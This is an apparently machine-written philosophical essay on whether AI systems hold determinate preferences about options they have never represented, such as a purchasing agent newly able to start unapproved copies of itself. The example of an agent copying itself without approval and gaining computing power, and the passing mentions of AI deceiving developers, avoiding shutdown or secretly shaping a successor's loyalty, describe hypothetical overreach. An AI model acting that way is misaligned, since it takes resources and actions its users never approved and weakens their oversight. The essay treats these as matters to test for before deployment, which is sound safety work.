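# Whether an AI system has determinate preferences over options it has never represented

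## What it means to prefer an option one has never thought of

A preference is a comparative evaluation, such as liking tea more than coffee. Economists and philosophers use preferences to explain and predict choice, and their standard models assume completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. An option is something an agent could do or bring about in a given situation, so completeness covers many options the agent has never heard of. Real people have not compared every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that they seldom need to, since someone who knows which of five objects she likes best can leave the other four unranked.

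This has become a practical question for AI systems because they gain abilities from one version to the next, and each new ability brings options that nobody has ever offered or described to the system. A system has a determinate preference about such an option if there is a single correct answer to whether it ranks the option above or below the alternatives. The issue is whether that answer exists before the system encounters the option.

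On the dispositional account, the preference already exists as a fact about how the system would respond to the option. Salt in a dry jar is still disposed to dissolve in water, and a man who finds plaid ties hideous still does while he thinks about lunch (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief*, 2006). *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* extends the idea to possibilities that have never crossed a person's mind. A guest in a shared flat hears singing from the shower and wonders whether it is her friend Bob or his landlord. The singer turns out to be another tenant, whose existence had not occurred to her. She would be mildly surprised if this were her first visit, but astonished if she were an old friend of the household. Something in her earlier state must explain the difference, and the paper counts it as an attitude towards the possibility she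 had not considered. The argument concerns belief, so applying it to preference requires a further step. A footnote also sets aside radically new concepts, for which the claim may fail.

On the constructed-preference account, an agent forms a preference over a new option only when it encounters the option, and the preference depends on the circumstances of the encounter. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic compares this view to that of a baseball umpire who says pitches are nothing until he calls them. He argues that people facing an important or unfamiliar choice don't consult a "master list" of preferences but work out an answer on the spot, and that the way they are asked affects the answer. In one experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, 87% of the people who chose the bet with the better chance of winning then set a higher selling price on the other bet.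 Since their ranking could change with the question even when they had both bets in front of them, it seems even less likely that people have a stable ranking of options they have not yet heard about.

There is also a position in between. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, model an agent that pays attention to some properties of its options and ignores the rest. They call the set of properties that count at a given moment the agent's motivational state, *M*. Underneath lies something more stable, a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. The agent's ranking of options follows from the two together:

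*x* ranks at least as high as *y* in state *M* if and only if {properties in *M* that *x* has} ≥ {properties in *M* that *y* has}

where ≥ is the weighing relation. Their example is cake. Say the agent puts sweet-and-healthy first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. While both properties count, it prefers a plain healthy cake to a sweet unhealthy one. Let only sweetness count and the preference reverses, though the weighing relation has not moved. A cake that the agent has never imagined gets its place by the same rule. So part of the answer about a new option can exist in advance (how the agent weighs the properties) while another part waits for the encounter (which properties count). Dietrich and List also allow the weighing relation to be silent about some combinations, and then there may be no ranking to derive.

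### How a language model produces a choice

Most of the evidence on AI preferences comes from language models. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers that define the function are its weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. The context varies from one use to the next. It consists of the operator's instructions, the user's request, the results of any software tools, and whatever the model has written so far.

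From the context the network computes a score *z* for each token, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The temperature, *T*, is a setting that concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities (sampling), adds it to the context and runs the network again.

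A model's choice is text generated in this way. When a model is offered suppliers A and B, its choice is the letter it outputs or, if it can operate other software, the command that places the order. If A has a probability of 0.7, the model picks A in about seven runs out of ten, and that figure may change if the question lists B first. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what the model prefers. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between pairs of tasks, in random order, and then fitted a single number to each task so that the numbers best accounted for all the choices. They write that models have preferences "in some sense" because the models reliably pick certain options over others.

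This reliability may come from training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, which contains people and fictional characters of every kind. Post-training is then meant to shape its behaviour, for instance by making highly rated answers more probable. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. The character that a model takes on in a conversation is its persona, and a preference may belong to the persona more than to the model.

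The rest of the context matters too. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), researchers varied the models' deployment setting and asked for the same comparisons. Across 50 outcomes from different domains, the rankings mostly held, but the rates at which the models would trade one outcome for another shifted by large factors. The paper describes a "context-indexed family of stances" rather than one fixed system of values. Dietrich and List's agent also has a family of rankings, one for each motivational state, so the finding leaves open whether something stable underlies the variation.

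Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps become part of the context that helps determine the answer. Two runs on the same request can therefore sample different considerations early on and end with different choices. If a language model constructs preferences at all, these steps are an obvious place for it to do so.

A model's weights, context and temperature determine the probability of every possible reply, including replies to texts that nobody has typed yet. This alone doesn't establish the dispositional account, because it is equally true of replies to gibberish and of opposite replies to two wordings of one question. The dispute is over whether the probabilities that concern a given option are ordered enough to amount to a ranking. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *A dispositional approach to attitudes*, takes a similar view of attitudes in general, on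 which having one is mainly a matter of fitting a whole profile of dispositions to an appropriate degree. Along the same lines, a workable definition of a preference for AI systems is a ranking of one option over another that shows in choice across many ways of putting the question.

Some philosophers would deny that a machine has preferences just because it fits the definition by choice. Mentalists take preferences to be states of mind, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they group machines with plants and institutions, as things whose behaviour one can at most interpret as choice. Functionalists define a preference by its role in evaluating alternatives and moving the agent to act, so they allow that a machine can have one. The definition by choice suits functionalists better, but a mentalist can still use it as shorthand for a pattern of behaviour. Nearly all of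 the dispute about new options remains when "preference" is read that way.

### A purchasing agent that can copy itself

Suppose a firm uses a language model to buy its supplies. Its developers trained the model to choose among approved suppliers on price, quality and delivery time, and it does this well. The firm then upgrades the software around the model, which lets the purchasing agent start copies of itself and have them all bargain at once. This would get the firm a lower price, but the user has not approved it, and the copies run on extra machines, which gives the agent control of more computing power. The alternative is to take the best offer from the approved list, as the agent has always done.

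Thousands of past orders help little in predicting what the agent will do. Every option in them had the user's approval, and none changed how much computing power the agent controlled. The orders show how the agent trades price against delivery time, but not how it trades price against approval, because that trade never came up. In Dietrich and List's exact version of the point, two weighing relations yield the same preferences whenever they agree on the combinations of properties that actually compete with one another. Two agents with identical purchasing records could therefore choose differently at the first chance to copy themselves.

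It also matters what the upgrade changes. If it only connects a new tool, the weights stay the same, and a preference that appears afterwards may have been there all along as a disposition. If the developers also retrained the model, they altered what had those dispositions, so the old agent's preferences are uncertain evidence of the new one's. The case with unchanged weights is easier to reason about, but retraining is a realistic case too. Developers increasingly look to post-training for gains in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, and they also use it to shape behaviour.

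### Four possible verdicts

Before the agent has thought of the new option, someone asks whether it prefers bargaining through copies to buying from the list. We can consider four answers.

One of the four verdicts is that the agent already has a preference for or against copying, and careful testing would merely uncover it. For example, post-training may have left the agent with a general ranking of approved actions above unapproved ones, which covers copying because the user has not allowed it. This is the only verdict under which the agent has a determinate preference in advance.

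The agent may instead have a stable gap in its preferences. It neither ranks one option above the other nor treats them as equally good, and learning more about them would not change this. Philosophers call preferences with such gaps incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. The purchasing agent would still do something when faced with the choice, since sampling always yields some output, but the output would not express a ranking.

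A preference may instead form only when the agent encounters the new option. Until then, the agent has no ranking of the two options, and either could come out ahead. It forms a ranking while reading the description of the new tool or partway through its written reasoning, and small details influence the result, such as whether the description opens with savings or with permissions. The preference may then be firm, so someone who tests the agent only at that stage could easily conclude that it had the preference from the start.

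Another possibility is that the agent has no preference about copying. Its answers would vary with the wording and order of the options, even after it had encountered copying and used it. It would have some probability of copying in each context, but no underlying ranking of the options.

The encyclopedia's entry on preferences classifies incompleteness in nearly the same way, by how the gap could be filled. Some gaps have only one resolution, which observation or reflection would reveal; this corresponds to the preference that already exists. Others have several possible resolutions, and which one will come about is undetermined, as with a preference that forms on contact. Gaps that cannot be resolved are the stable ones. The scheme has no counterpart to the verdict that there is no preference at all, presumably because anyone who classifies a person's preferences assumes she has some.

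Each verdict applies to one system and one pair of options. The same agent could have a settled preference against lying to suppliers and no settled preference about copying. The line between discovering a preference and constructing one is also not sharp. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than eleven, without having stored the second belief. One common explanation, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, is that the second belief follows swiftly from the first, but swiftness comes in degrees. The same problem arises for preferences. An agent that goes in one step from "the user has not approved this" to "do not start copies" has hardly constructed anything. An agent that gets there after pages of weighing savings against permissions perhaps has. In cases between these, there may be no fact about whether the agent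 discovered its preference or constructed it.

Whether the preference already exists matters for safety because developers test a system before they give it new abilities. A good enough test could reveal an existing preference for copying before the upgrade. No test at that stage can find a preference that has yet to form, so developers should then take care over how the agent first encounters the option. If the gap in the agent's preferences persists even then, incidental factors at the time of the choice will decide the outcome.

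Anyone judging a real case should first ask whether the option is new to the system. A system may already represent an option that nobody has offered it. For example, a model that has read widely has read about programs that copy themselves, so it may already have formed some internal state that stands for copying. The philosopher Elliott counts someone as unaware of a proposition only if they lack the basic resources to represent it, which is a much stricter test than never having considered it. The next step is to set a standard for what counts as a preference, including how much consistency it requires, across how many ways of asking, and how to tell a missing preference from a tie. Test results don't mean much without that standard, whether they come from the system's choices or from inside the network. What to do about the upgrade depends on the verdict those results support.

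## Checking whether an option is new to the system

An option can be new to a system in three ways. It is unavailable if the system has never been able to act on it, undescribed if the training text contained no description of it, and unrepresented if the system has no internal state that stands for it. When the firm's upgrade lets the purchasing agent start copies of itself, copying becomes available. It was probably already described and represented, since the underlying model was trained on text about programs that copy themselves.

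The three also differ in other cases. The firm's in-house ordering software may have a button for splitting an order between two warehouses. No public text mentions the button, but the agent could press it from its first day and knows enough about orders and warehouses to work out what the button does. An option can also appear in the training text and still be unrepresented, because a single obscure passage may leave no trace in the weights.

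A system can also represent an option without having a preference about it. *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (Bradley 2022) sorts possibilities into four layers by how close they are to a person's attention. The first layer contains those she is thinking about. The second contains those she has a view on without thinking about them, such as whether there is milk in her fridge. The third contains those she could easily consider but has no view on, such as whether most people in Kathmandu keep milk in their fridges. The fourth contains those she cannot conceive of. The ancient Egyptians, for example, could not conceive of smartphones and so had no opinion about which has the best battery. For the purchasing agent, copying could be in any of the first three layers. The dispositional and constructed-preference accounts disagree mainly about the third.

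In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. Absent-mindedness is therefore a kind of unawareness. This definition suits the study of decisions, but a tester needs to distinguish absent-mindedness from a missing concept, because a reminder can fix only the former.

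### Options that models have read about

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI systems that deceive their developers, avoid shutdown and gather power, so these options are familiar to them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist to remove text about AI from a training set, and it flagged 9.30% of the pre-training data. That figure overstates the amount of text about AI takeover, because the list covered general discussion of AI as well as hostile machines such as HAL 9000. Still, the team found enough material in blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety to have a language model write 4,174 questions about how an AI would act. One asks whether an AI that is designing its successor would secretly make it loyal to its own values. Such text also influences what models choose, but that is a separate question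 from whether the options are new to them.

The options that people fear most are usually ones a model can represent but cannot take. A developer can describe self-copying to the purchasing agent and ask about it before the upgrade. The agent may never have combined the ideas of copies of itself, haggling with a paper supplier, and machines the user pays for, but it can already represent each of them.

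Options that are new in the strongest sense would depend on technology or concepts that nobody has described yet. Bradley points out that nobody can give an example from their own case, but there are historical examples. Steele and Stefánsson mention the global greenhouse effect, which was once a new combination of concepts, and the electron, which was an entirely new concept. A model that has the component concepts can probably form the combination when someone describes it. An entirely new concept is harder, and an AI system that does scientific research could encounter one. It might discover an unnamed physical effect and, with it, a way to build machines that no text mentions. It would then represent the option of building them before anyone had described it.

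Models trained only on old text can stand in for systems facing an option they have never represented. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model trained on text from before 1931 and suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter (1935) and xerography (1942). However, an invention's concept can be much older than its patent, since people were already writing about helicopters in the nineteenth century.

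### New kinds of an old option, and wholly new options

Something new to a system may or may not fall under an option the system already had. In refinement it does, because a known possibility turns out to have kinds, while in expansion the new possibility lies outside all the old ones. *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* sets out Bradley's example about tomorrow's weather. Someone has considered cloud, rain, snow and sun, each either hot or cold. If it occurs to her that the air might be humid, every possibility splits in two. A probability of 0.2 for cold and cloudy should then stay at 0.2, shared between humid and not humid. If it occurs to her that there might be mist, which excludes the other four, the old probabilities must shrink to make room but should keep their proportions. If cold rain was four times as likely as cold snow, it should still be.

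Philosophers have developed accounts of unawareness mainly for states of the world. Steele and Stefánsson set unawareness of options aside, though they think it plausible that their model covers it. If it does, an agent that discovers a wholly new option should keep its ranking of the old ones, but we can't infer from this where the new one belongs.

Refinement helps less than one might expect, because the value of an option may not constrain the value of a new kind of that option. In the decision theory that Bradley builds on, an option's value is the average of the values of its kinds, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the purchasing agent values bargaining at 10 and has always assumed that one agent does the bargaining. Copying then had zero weight, so any value for copying is consistent with the 10.

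For the purchasing agent, copying is a refinement because it is a new kind of bargaining, and an expansion because it lies outside approved bargaining, the only kind the agent had done until now. The guest who hears singing in the shower is in a similar position, because "Bob" and "the tenant" are the same person to her until she learns of the other tenant. Bradley argues that in her case one must first choose how the old possibilities map onto the new ones, and he accepts that the grounds for choosing still need work. The agent's preference about copying depends almost entirely on that choice, because copying inherits some favour if the agent favoured bargaining as such, but none if it favoured approved bargaining.

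De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that all growth in awareness is refinement. In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or poetry. On her view, this person already has a catch-all possibility, roughly "something else", and learning about short stories divides it. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can grasp all the other ways the world might be.

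An agent could have a determinate preference about an option it has never represented if a catch-all rule covers that option. Suppose developers train an agent to decline any action that is not on an approved list. If the training works, the agent ranks every unlisted action below the listed ones, including actions for which it has no concept, provided that it recognises them as unlisted when they come up.

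### Carrying values into a new model of the world

Sometimes an agent's whole picture of the world changes, and its old options change with it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents with a utility function, which gives each state of the world a number for how good it is. These states belong to the agent's ontology, meaning its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model, its utility function may no longer apply to anything, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent may aim to keep a region at a certain temperature and understand temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic, its goal refers to things that the new model may not contain.

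De Blanc's solution is to translate the states and let the values follow. For each state *s* of the new model, the agent works out the probability φ(*t* | *s*) that it corresponds to each old state *t*, and takes the average of the old values:

*U*_new(*s*) = Σₜ φ(*t* | *s*) × *U*_old(*t*)

To find φ, a program searches for translations between the two models, in both directions, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. These are predictions about what each action leads to and what the agent will see.

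He tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that there are five squares. In the best translation the program found, the two ends match the old ends, the new second square matches the old second, and the new fourth matches the old third. The middle square has no clear counterpart, so the program splits it almost evenly, 0.503 to the old second square and 0.496 to the old third. The right end keeps its value of 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would hope.

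This goal is an easy one to carry over, because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. Suppose it had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares instead, a variant that de Blanc does not consider. His translation would then give these values:

| Square in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
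| Value if the goal was the old third square | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The old third square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor these are different squares, the third and the fourth, and the agent's original values don't determine which one it wanted. The translation favours the fourth and gives the third about half as much credit, only because of how the squares connect.

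The method has other arbitrary parts. The search ended at several different translations depending on its random starting point, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. He also had to choose how to measure the quality of a translation, and another measure might favour another translation. He calls the method ad hoc. It would also take too much computation for large models of the world.

Nobody can run this calculation on the purchasing agent, because a language model doesn't come with a utility function over a list of states. But the corridor example shows that an agent can have a determinate preference under one model of the world and lose it when it moves to another, even though its values haven't changed.

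### When a language model represents a new task

The internal state a language model computes from its context keeps changing, so the model can begin to represent something partway through a conversation. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) investigated when this happens. They gave models a series of question-and-answer examples, such as words with their opposites or countries with their capitals, and then examined the activations, the numbers a network computes at each token.

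The researchers first fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations, to identify which of 14 tasks the examples belonged to. Once the model had read one full example, the probes were almost always right at nearly every position in the text. To test whether the activations could also make a model do the task, the researchers copied them from one token into a prompt with no examples and checked whether the model now answered correctly. This generally worked only with the colon just before an answer. Copying from other tokens did almost nothing for most tasks. More examples made the colon's activations more effective, except in two counting tasks. When a prompt chained different tasks together, the colon's activations carried only the next task.

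The purchasing agent might likewise carry some trace of copying through a whole negotiation but not form a representation that can guide its actions until it is about to act. That would fit the constructed-preference account, but Li and colleagues studied tasks rather than preferences, so their results are not evidence that preferences are constructed. The tasks were also simple and surely familiar from training. The researchers copied only one token at one layer, so they could have missed representations that are spread more widely.

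### How to judge whether an option is new

A tester can most easily check whether an option has been available to the system, using a record of the tools and permissions it has had. To check whether the option is new in other ways, the tester can search the training text, question the system and probe its activations.

The search should look for descriptions as well as names, because a text can describe self-copying without using the term. Even then, finding nothing is weak evidence that the option is new to the system. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their training text to exclude anything written after 1913, but their model still gave answers that drew on the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to long-running publications catalogued under the year the series began. Finding a match can also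 mislead, because the model may have learned nothing from the passage.

A tester who cannot search the training text can measure how low a probability the model assigns to a description of the option, which researchers call surprise. Luo and colleagues did this for 2,344 historical events. Their model's surprise began to rise around 1913, while that of a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, stayed fairly level. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which concerns a model of classical Chinese, also stresses the need for a control model. Without one, a tester could mistake unusual wording for an unfamiliar idea. Even when average surprise is high, a few particular facts may have leaked into the training text.

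Next, the tester asks the system to define the option and work out some consequences, since a model may be able to repeat a definition that it cannot use. A poor answer may only mean that the model is bad at answering questions. When Luo and colleagues asked talkie about events from before its own cutoff, the version without instruction training gave the right year and some correct detail for 2.9% of them, and the version with instruction training did so for 34.5%. Much of that knowledge was presumably in the weights before instruction training.

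A good answer can mislead because the model may have learned the concept from the question. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) describes how the makers of the model, talkie, tested it on programming, although its training text predates programming. They showed it a few sample Python programs, and in one task they gave it the encoder for a simple cipher and asked it to write the decoder. This measures what a model can learn from its context, not what it already knew. To find out what the purchasing agent already knows about copying, the tester should first ask about the option by name alone in a fresh conversation, and describe it only afterwards. If the agent answers well only after the description, it may have known the idea under another name or worked it out on the spot, and its answers won't show which.

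Probing has a similar weakness. The network must read something about copying before there are relevant activations to probe, so a positive result may reflect a representation that the text has just produced. The tester can run the same probe on an invented option, described at the same length and in equally ordinary words. If the probe responds just as strongly, it is probably detecting the form of the description. Positive results also call for caution because Li and colleagues' probes could identify a task at many positions where the activations could not make a model perform it. A negative result may mean only that the tester looked at the wrong token or layer.

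None of these checks works for an option that depends on a concept nobody has yet, because nobody can write the search terms, the question or the text for the probe. The closest substitute is to take a model like talkie, choose a concept that first appeared after its training text ends, explain the concept to the model, and see how it ranks options that depend on that concept.

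## Preferences as dispositions that exist before the option is met

The main argument for the dispositional account uses the example of a guest who hears someone singing in the shower. The philosopher Anna Mahtani makes it in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* against Bradley, who holds that an agent can form attitudes only towards possibilities it is aware of. On his view, a guest who was unaware that there might be a second tenant had no attitude towards that possibility, whether she was a first-time visitor or an old friend of the household.

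Mahtani objects that the difference in the guest's surprise then has no psychological explanation. The attitude that would explain it need not show in any thought or action. It consists of dispositions or causes them. Similarly, someone who can't recall the answer to a quiz question may still know it and will recognise it when she hears it.

Bradley could reply that other beliefs the old friend already had, for example that her hosts tell her everything, are enough to make the news astonishing. She was disposed to form an attitude towards the tenant once she heard of him, which is different from already having one.

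Mahtani's other case involves a fair ten pence coin. An onlooker thinks the tails side always shows a lion, then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If the new possibility gets a probability of 0.2 in both cases (a figure chosen for illustration), sensible revisions look like this:

| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer in the shower | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
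| Coin toss | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

In the flat case, the new possibility takes its probability equally from the landlord and Bob. In the coin case, the whole 0.2 comes from the lion, because a second design for tails doesn't make tails any likelier. The two cases start with the same probabilities and have the same logical structure, so something else must determine how the probabilities change. Mahtani suggests that it is the person's earlier attitudes towards the possibilities she had not considered.

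One can again reply that the onlooker knew the coin was fair, so she needs no earlier attitude towards Stonehenge. But anyone who replies this way still accepts that her earlier state fixes her response to the new possibility, and that her probabilities for the old possibilities don't reveal that response. The remaining dispute is whether to call the earlier state an attitude towards the new possibility or only the material for one. For predicting an agent, it matters more whether that state leads to a single response however the news arrives.

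In a footnote, Mahtani sets aside radically new concepts, childhood learning and transformative experiences. The last is the philosopher L. A. Paul's term for experiences, such as having a first child, that can change what a person values in ways she cannot foresee. Retraining the purchasing agent would be rather like one, because it can change the values the agent would apply to the new option.

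### From surprise to choice

The argument carries over to preference if agents respond differently to an option that is new to all of them. Suppose two purchasing agents have identical records and the firm gives both the tool for starting copies. One agent starts copies at once and the other asks the user first. By Mahtani's reasoning, something in their earlier states explains the difference.

Sampling can make the two agents choose differently by chance, so each should face the choice many times. If one starts copies in 98 runs out of 100 and the other in 3, they differed beforehand. If each starts copies in about half its runs, the difference between their first runs was due to chance, and there is no earlier attitude to infer from it.

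Testing for the disposition also introduces the option, which is a second complication. Mahtani notes that when we measure people's degrees of belief by the bets they would accept, offering a bet may itself bring the possibility to their attention. Similarly, a developer who asks the purchasing agent about copying makes it encounter that option. A single answer is consistent with both the dispositional account, on which it reveals an existing preference, and the constructed-preference account, on which the question may have produced the preference. The dispositional account gains support only if the agent gives the same answer after encountering the option in many different ways.

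### A stable ranking of properties

Dietrich and List's model shows what could stay the same across those encounters. In their cake example, one weighing relation produces four rankings of the same four cakes, depending on which properties count for the agent at the time:

| What counts | Ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | sweet healthy > plain healthy > sweet unhealthy > plain unhealthy |
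| Sweetness | both sweet cakes > both plain cakes |
| Health | both healthy cakes > both unhealthy cakes |
| Neither | all four tie |

Dietrich and List also prove that a single weighing relation of this kind generates all of an agent's changing preferences exactly when two conditions hold. First, the agent is indifferent between options that are alike in every property that counts. Second, when another property starts to count, the agent's preference between any two options that lack it stays the same. The result assumes that the overlap of any two possible motivational states is also a possible state.

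A developer can test for the second condition. Suppose the purchasing agent prefers supplier A to supplier B, and the developer adds a remark to its instructions about the merits of recycled packaging, which neither supplier offers. If the agent switches to B, and the remark did nothing except make packaging relevant to the choice, then the agent's choices don't follow a single weighing relation. The test matters because language models shift their trade-offs from one setting to another. A model that passed many such tests could still have stable values despite these shifts.

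On the thinnest reading that Dietrich and List offer, the weighing relation is a disposition. Ranking "healthy" above "sweet" means only that the agent is disposed to prefer an option whose salient property is health to one whose salient property is sweetness. On a richer reading, the relation represents the agent's judgements about which combinations of properties are better. They add that the agent need not have direct access to the relation, so a language model could have one and still misreport it.

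### What past orders leave open

An agent's preferences fix its weighing relation only for combinations of properties that compete with one another. What the purchasing agent's past orders leave open therefore depends on which properties count:

| What counts for the agent | Past choice: cheaper offer or dearer offer, both approved | New choice: copying or the list |
|---|---|---|
| Price | cheaper offer | copying |
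| Approval | tie | open |
| Price and approval | cheaper offer | open |

If both properties count, the new choice is between "cheaper" alone and "approved" alone. Training never included that comparison, at least in the purchasing task. The past orders fit a weighing relation that ranks "approved" higher just as well as one that ranks "cheaper" higher.

If only price counts, as in the first row, the new choice is like every earlier one, and the agent already prefers copying. The orders cannot show whether approval ever counted, because an agent that ignored approval and one that cared about it would both have bought the cheaper approved offer every time. So the agent may have a determinate preference for copying simply because nothing has ever led it to consider approval.

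Suppose that both properties do count. A dispositional theorist will say that the weighing relation already ranks "cheaper" against "approved", and that the past orders just didn't reveal the ranking. An opponent will say that the relation doesn't rank this pair until the agent faces it. The uniqueness result can't settle the dispute, because it shows how far a given set of preferences fixes the relation, and the two sides disagree about whether the agent's preference about copying belongs in that set.

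Evidence from other tasks could help, since the underlying model has probably met conflicts between permission and savings before, perhaps when booking travel. Dietrich and List call a weighing relation separable if adding the same properties to both sides never changes the ranking. An agent with a separable relation that ranked "approved" above "cheaper" for flights would do the same for office paper, as long as the options were otherwise alike. But copying also gives the agent control of more computing power, and separability doesn't determine how an agent weighs an additional property that only one of the options has.

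A developer could instead set up the missing comparison. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) review earlier work showing that an observer who can design an agent's situations can in principle identify its goal from its behaviour, but only if the agent sees everything relevant, pursues the goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new settings. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. They also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that such inferences are strictly limited when circumstances differ from those already observed, as they would after the firm's upgrade.

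### Which properties count, and why

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz likes the general approach but objects that Dietrich and List don't give an informative account of what makes a property count, or in his term, "selected". Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee happens to come in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup counts would predict her choice correctly, although colour isn't her reason. If we stipulate that the selected properties are her reasons, the model takes reasons for granted and cannot explain them.

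The purchasing agent raises the same problem as the coloured cups. In its past orders, buying from a supplier on the list always went together with using a method the user had approved, so the record fits a response to either property. If copies of the agent bargain with suppliers on the list, the option has the first property but lacks the second. Whether the agent already disfavours copying therefore depends on which property it was responding to, and the model gives no way to find out.

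Schwarz also distinguishes the things people ultimately care about from reasons that matter only because of those things. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but for most people only because the umbrella helps them stay warm and dry. Dietrich and List's model covers only the things people ultimately care about.

Approval may matter to the purchasing agent in itself, or only because the firm cancels unapproved orders. In the second case, the agent's attitude to copying depends on what it expects to happen. If it learned that orders placed by copies go through without a check, it would have no remaining reason to prefer the approved list, even though its values had not changed.

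Dietrich and List answer the complaint that their model could explain any behaviour after the fact. A full prediction requires hypotheses about which motivational states are possible for the agent, which observable contexts bring them about, and what the weighing relation is. Even one hypothesis can rule something out. For example, if at most three properties ever count at once, the agent can sort its options into at most 2³ = 8 levels. Anyone who claims that an AI system already has a preference about a new option should likewise say beforehand which contexts will make which properties count. Otherwise, they can attribute any reversal to a change in what counted.

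### Whether fixed weights settle the question

One could argue that the purchasing agent already has a preference about copying. A language model's fixed weights determine how likely it is to give any reply to any prompt, including any description of copying. The agent is therefore already disposed to respond to copying in a particular way, which amounts to a preference if preferences are dispositions.

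The problem is in the argument's last step. The argument establishes that the system has a disposition towards each description of copying, but an option can be described in any number of ways. It can also come up in different contexts, such as in a tool's manual or a user's message, at the start of a negotiation or after fifty failed offers. The system has a preference about the option only if its dispositions across these descriptions and contexts agree.

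Suppose a tester writes 20 paraphrases of the choice between copying and the list, runs each one many times, and records which option the agent chooses more often. One agent chooses the list more often under 19 paraphrases and copying under 1. Another agent splits 11 to 9. Both agents have fixed weights and a definite distribution for every paraphrase, so the argument applies equally to both, but only the first shows anything like a ranking. If each paraphrase were equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 1 would occur about once in 25,000 tests, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 9 would occur in 82% of them.

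A defender of the argument might reply that the weights also fix the average result over all 20 paraphrases, so the second agent prefers the list, 11 to 9. But that result depends on how much each paraphrase counts, and nothing about the agent seems to settle that. If each of the nine dissenting paraphrases counted a quarter more, the majority would reverse. To reverse the first agent's 19 to 1 majority, the single dissenting paraphrase would have to count more than 19 times as much as any other. The first agent's ranking therefore holds under almost any reasonable way of counting the paraphrases, which is a good reason to call it determinate.

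The tester should still look at the paraphrases. Twenty sentences by one author are not independent, and if they all mention the list first, a split of 19 to 1 may reflect only the order. An even split can also mislead. Perhaps the agent chose the list in the 11 paraphrases that mentioned the missing approval and chose copying in the 9 that mentioned only the savings. It would then be responding consistently to what it reads. In Dietrich and List's terms, it prefers the list when approval counts and copying when only price counts.

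That raises the question of which texts describe the same option. A sentence that doesn't mention that approval is missing is arguably not a paraphrase, so the fairest test gives all the relevant facts every time and varies only the wording. If the agent's choices still depend on the wording, Dietrich and List could say that different wordings make different properties matter to the agent. Schwarz points out that, to explain such framing effects, their model would need properties so fine-grained that an outcome might no longer determine which of them it has. The agent would then be ranking descriptions, and the option itself would have no settled place in the ranking.

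No exact score marks where a preference begins. A split of 19 to 1 is clearly enough, 11 to 9 clearly isn't, and 15 to 5 could reasonably be judged either way. This is compatible with the dispositional account, since dispositions come in degrees, but it means that for some agents there is no definite answer to whether they have a determinate preference.

Researchers can also vary a situation without rewording it. Arghal and colleagues had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square through grids with walls, then gave it the same grids reflected, rotated, transposed, or with the start and goal swapped. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on any measure of its performance. A preference for reaching the goal requires this kind of consistency, although the task was simple and the prompt stated the goal.

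The team then added a key to some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In grids with no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

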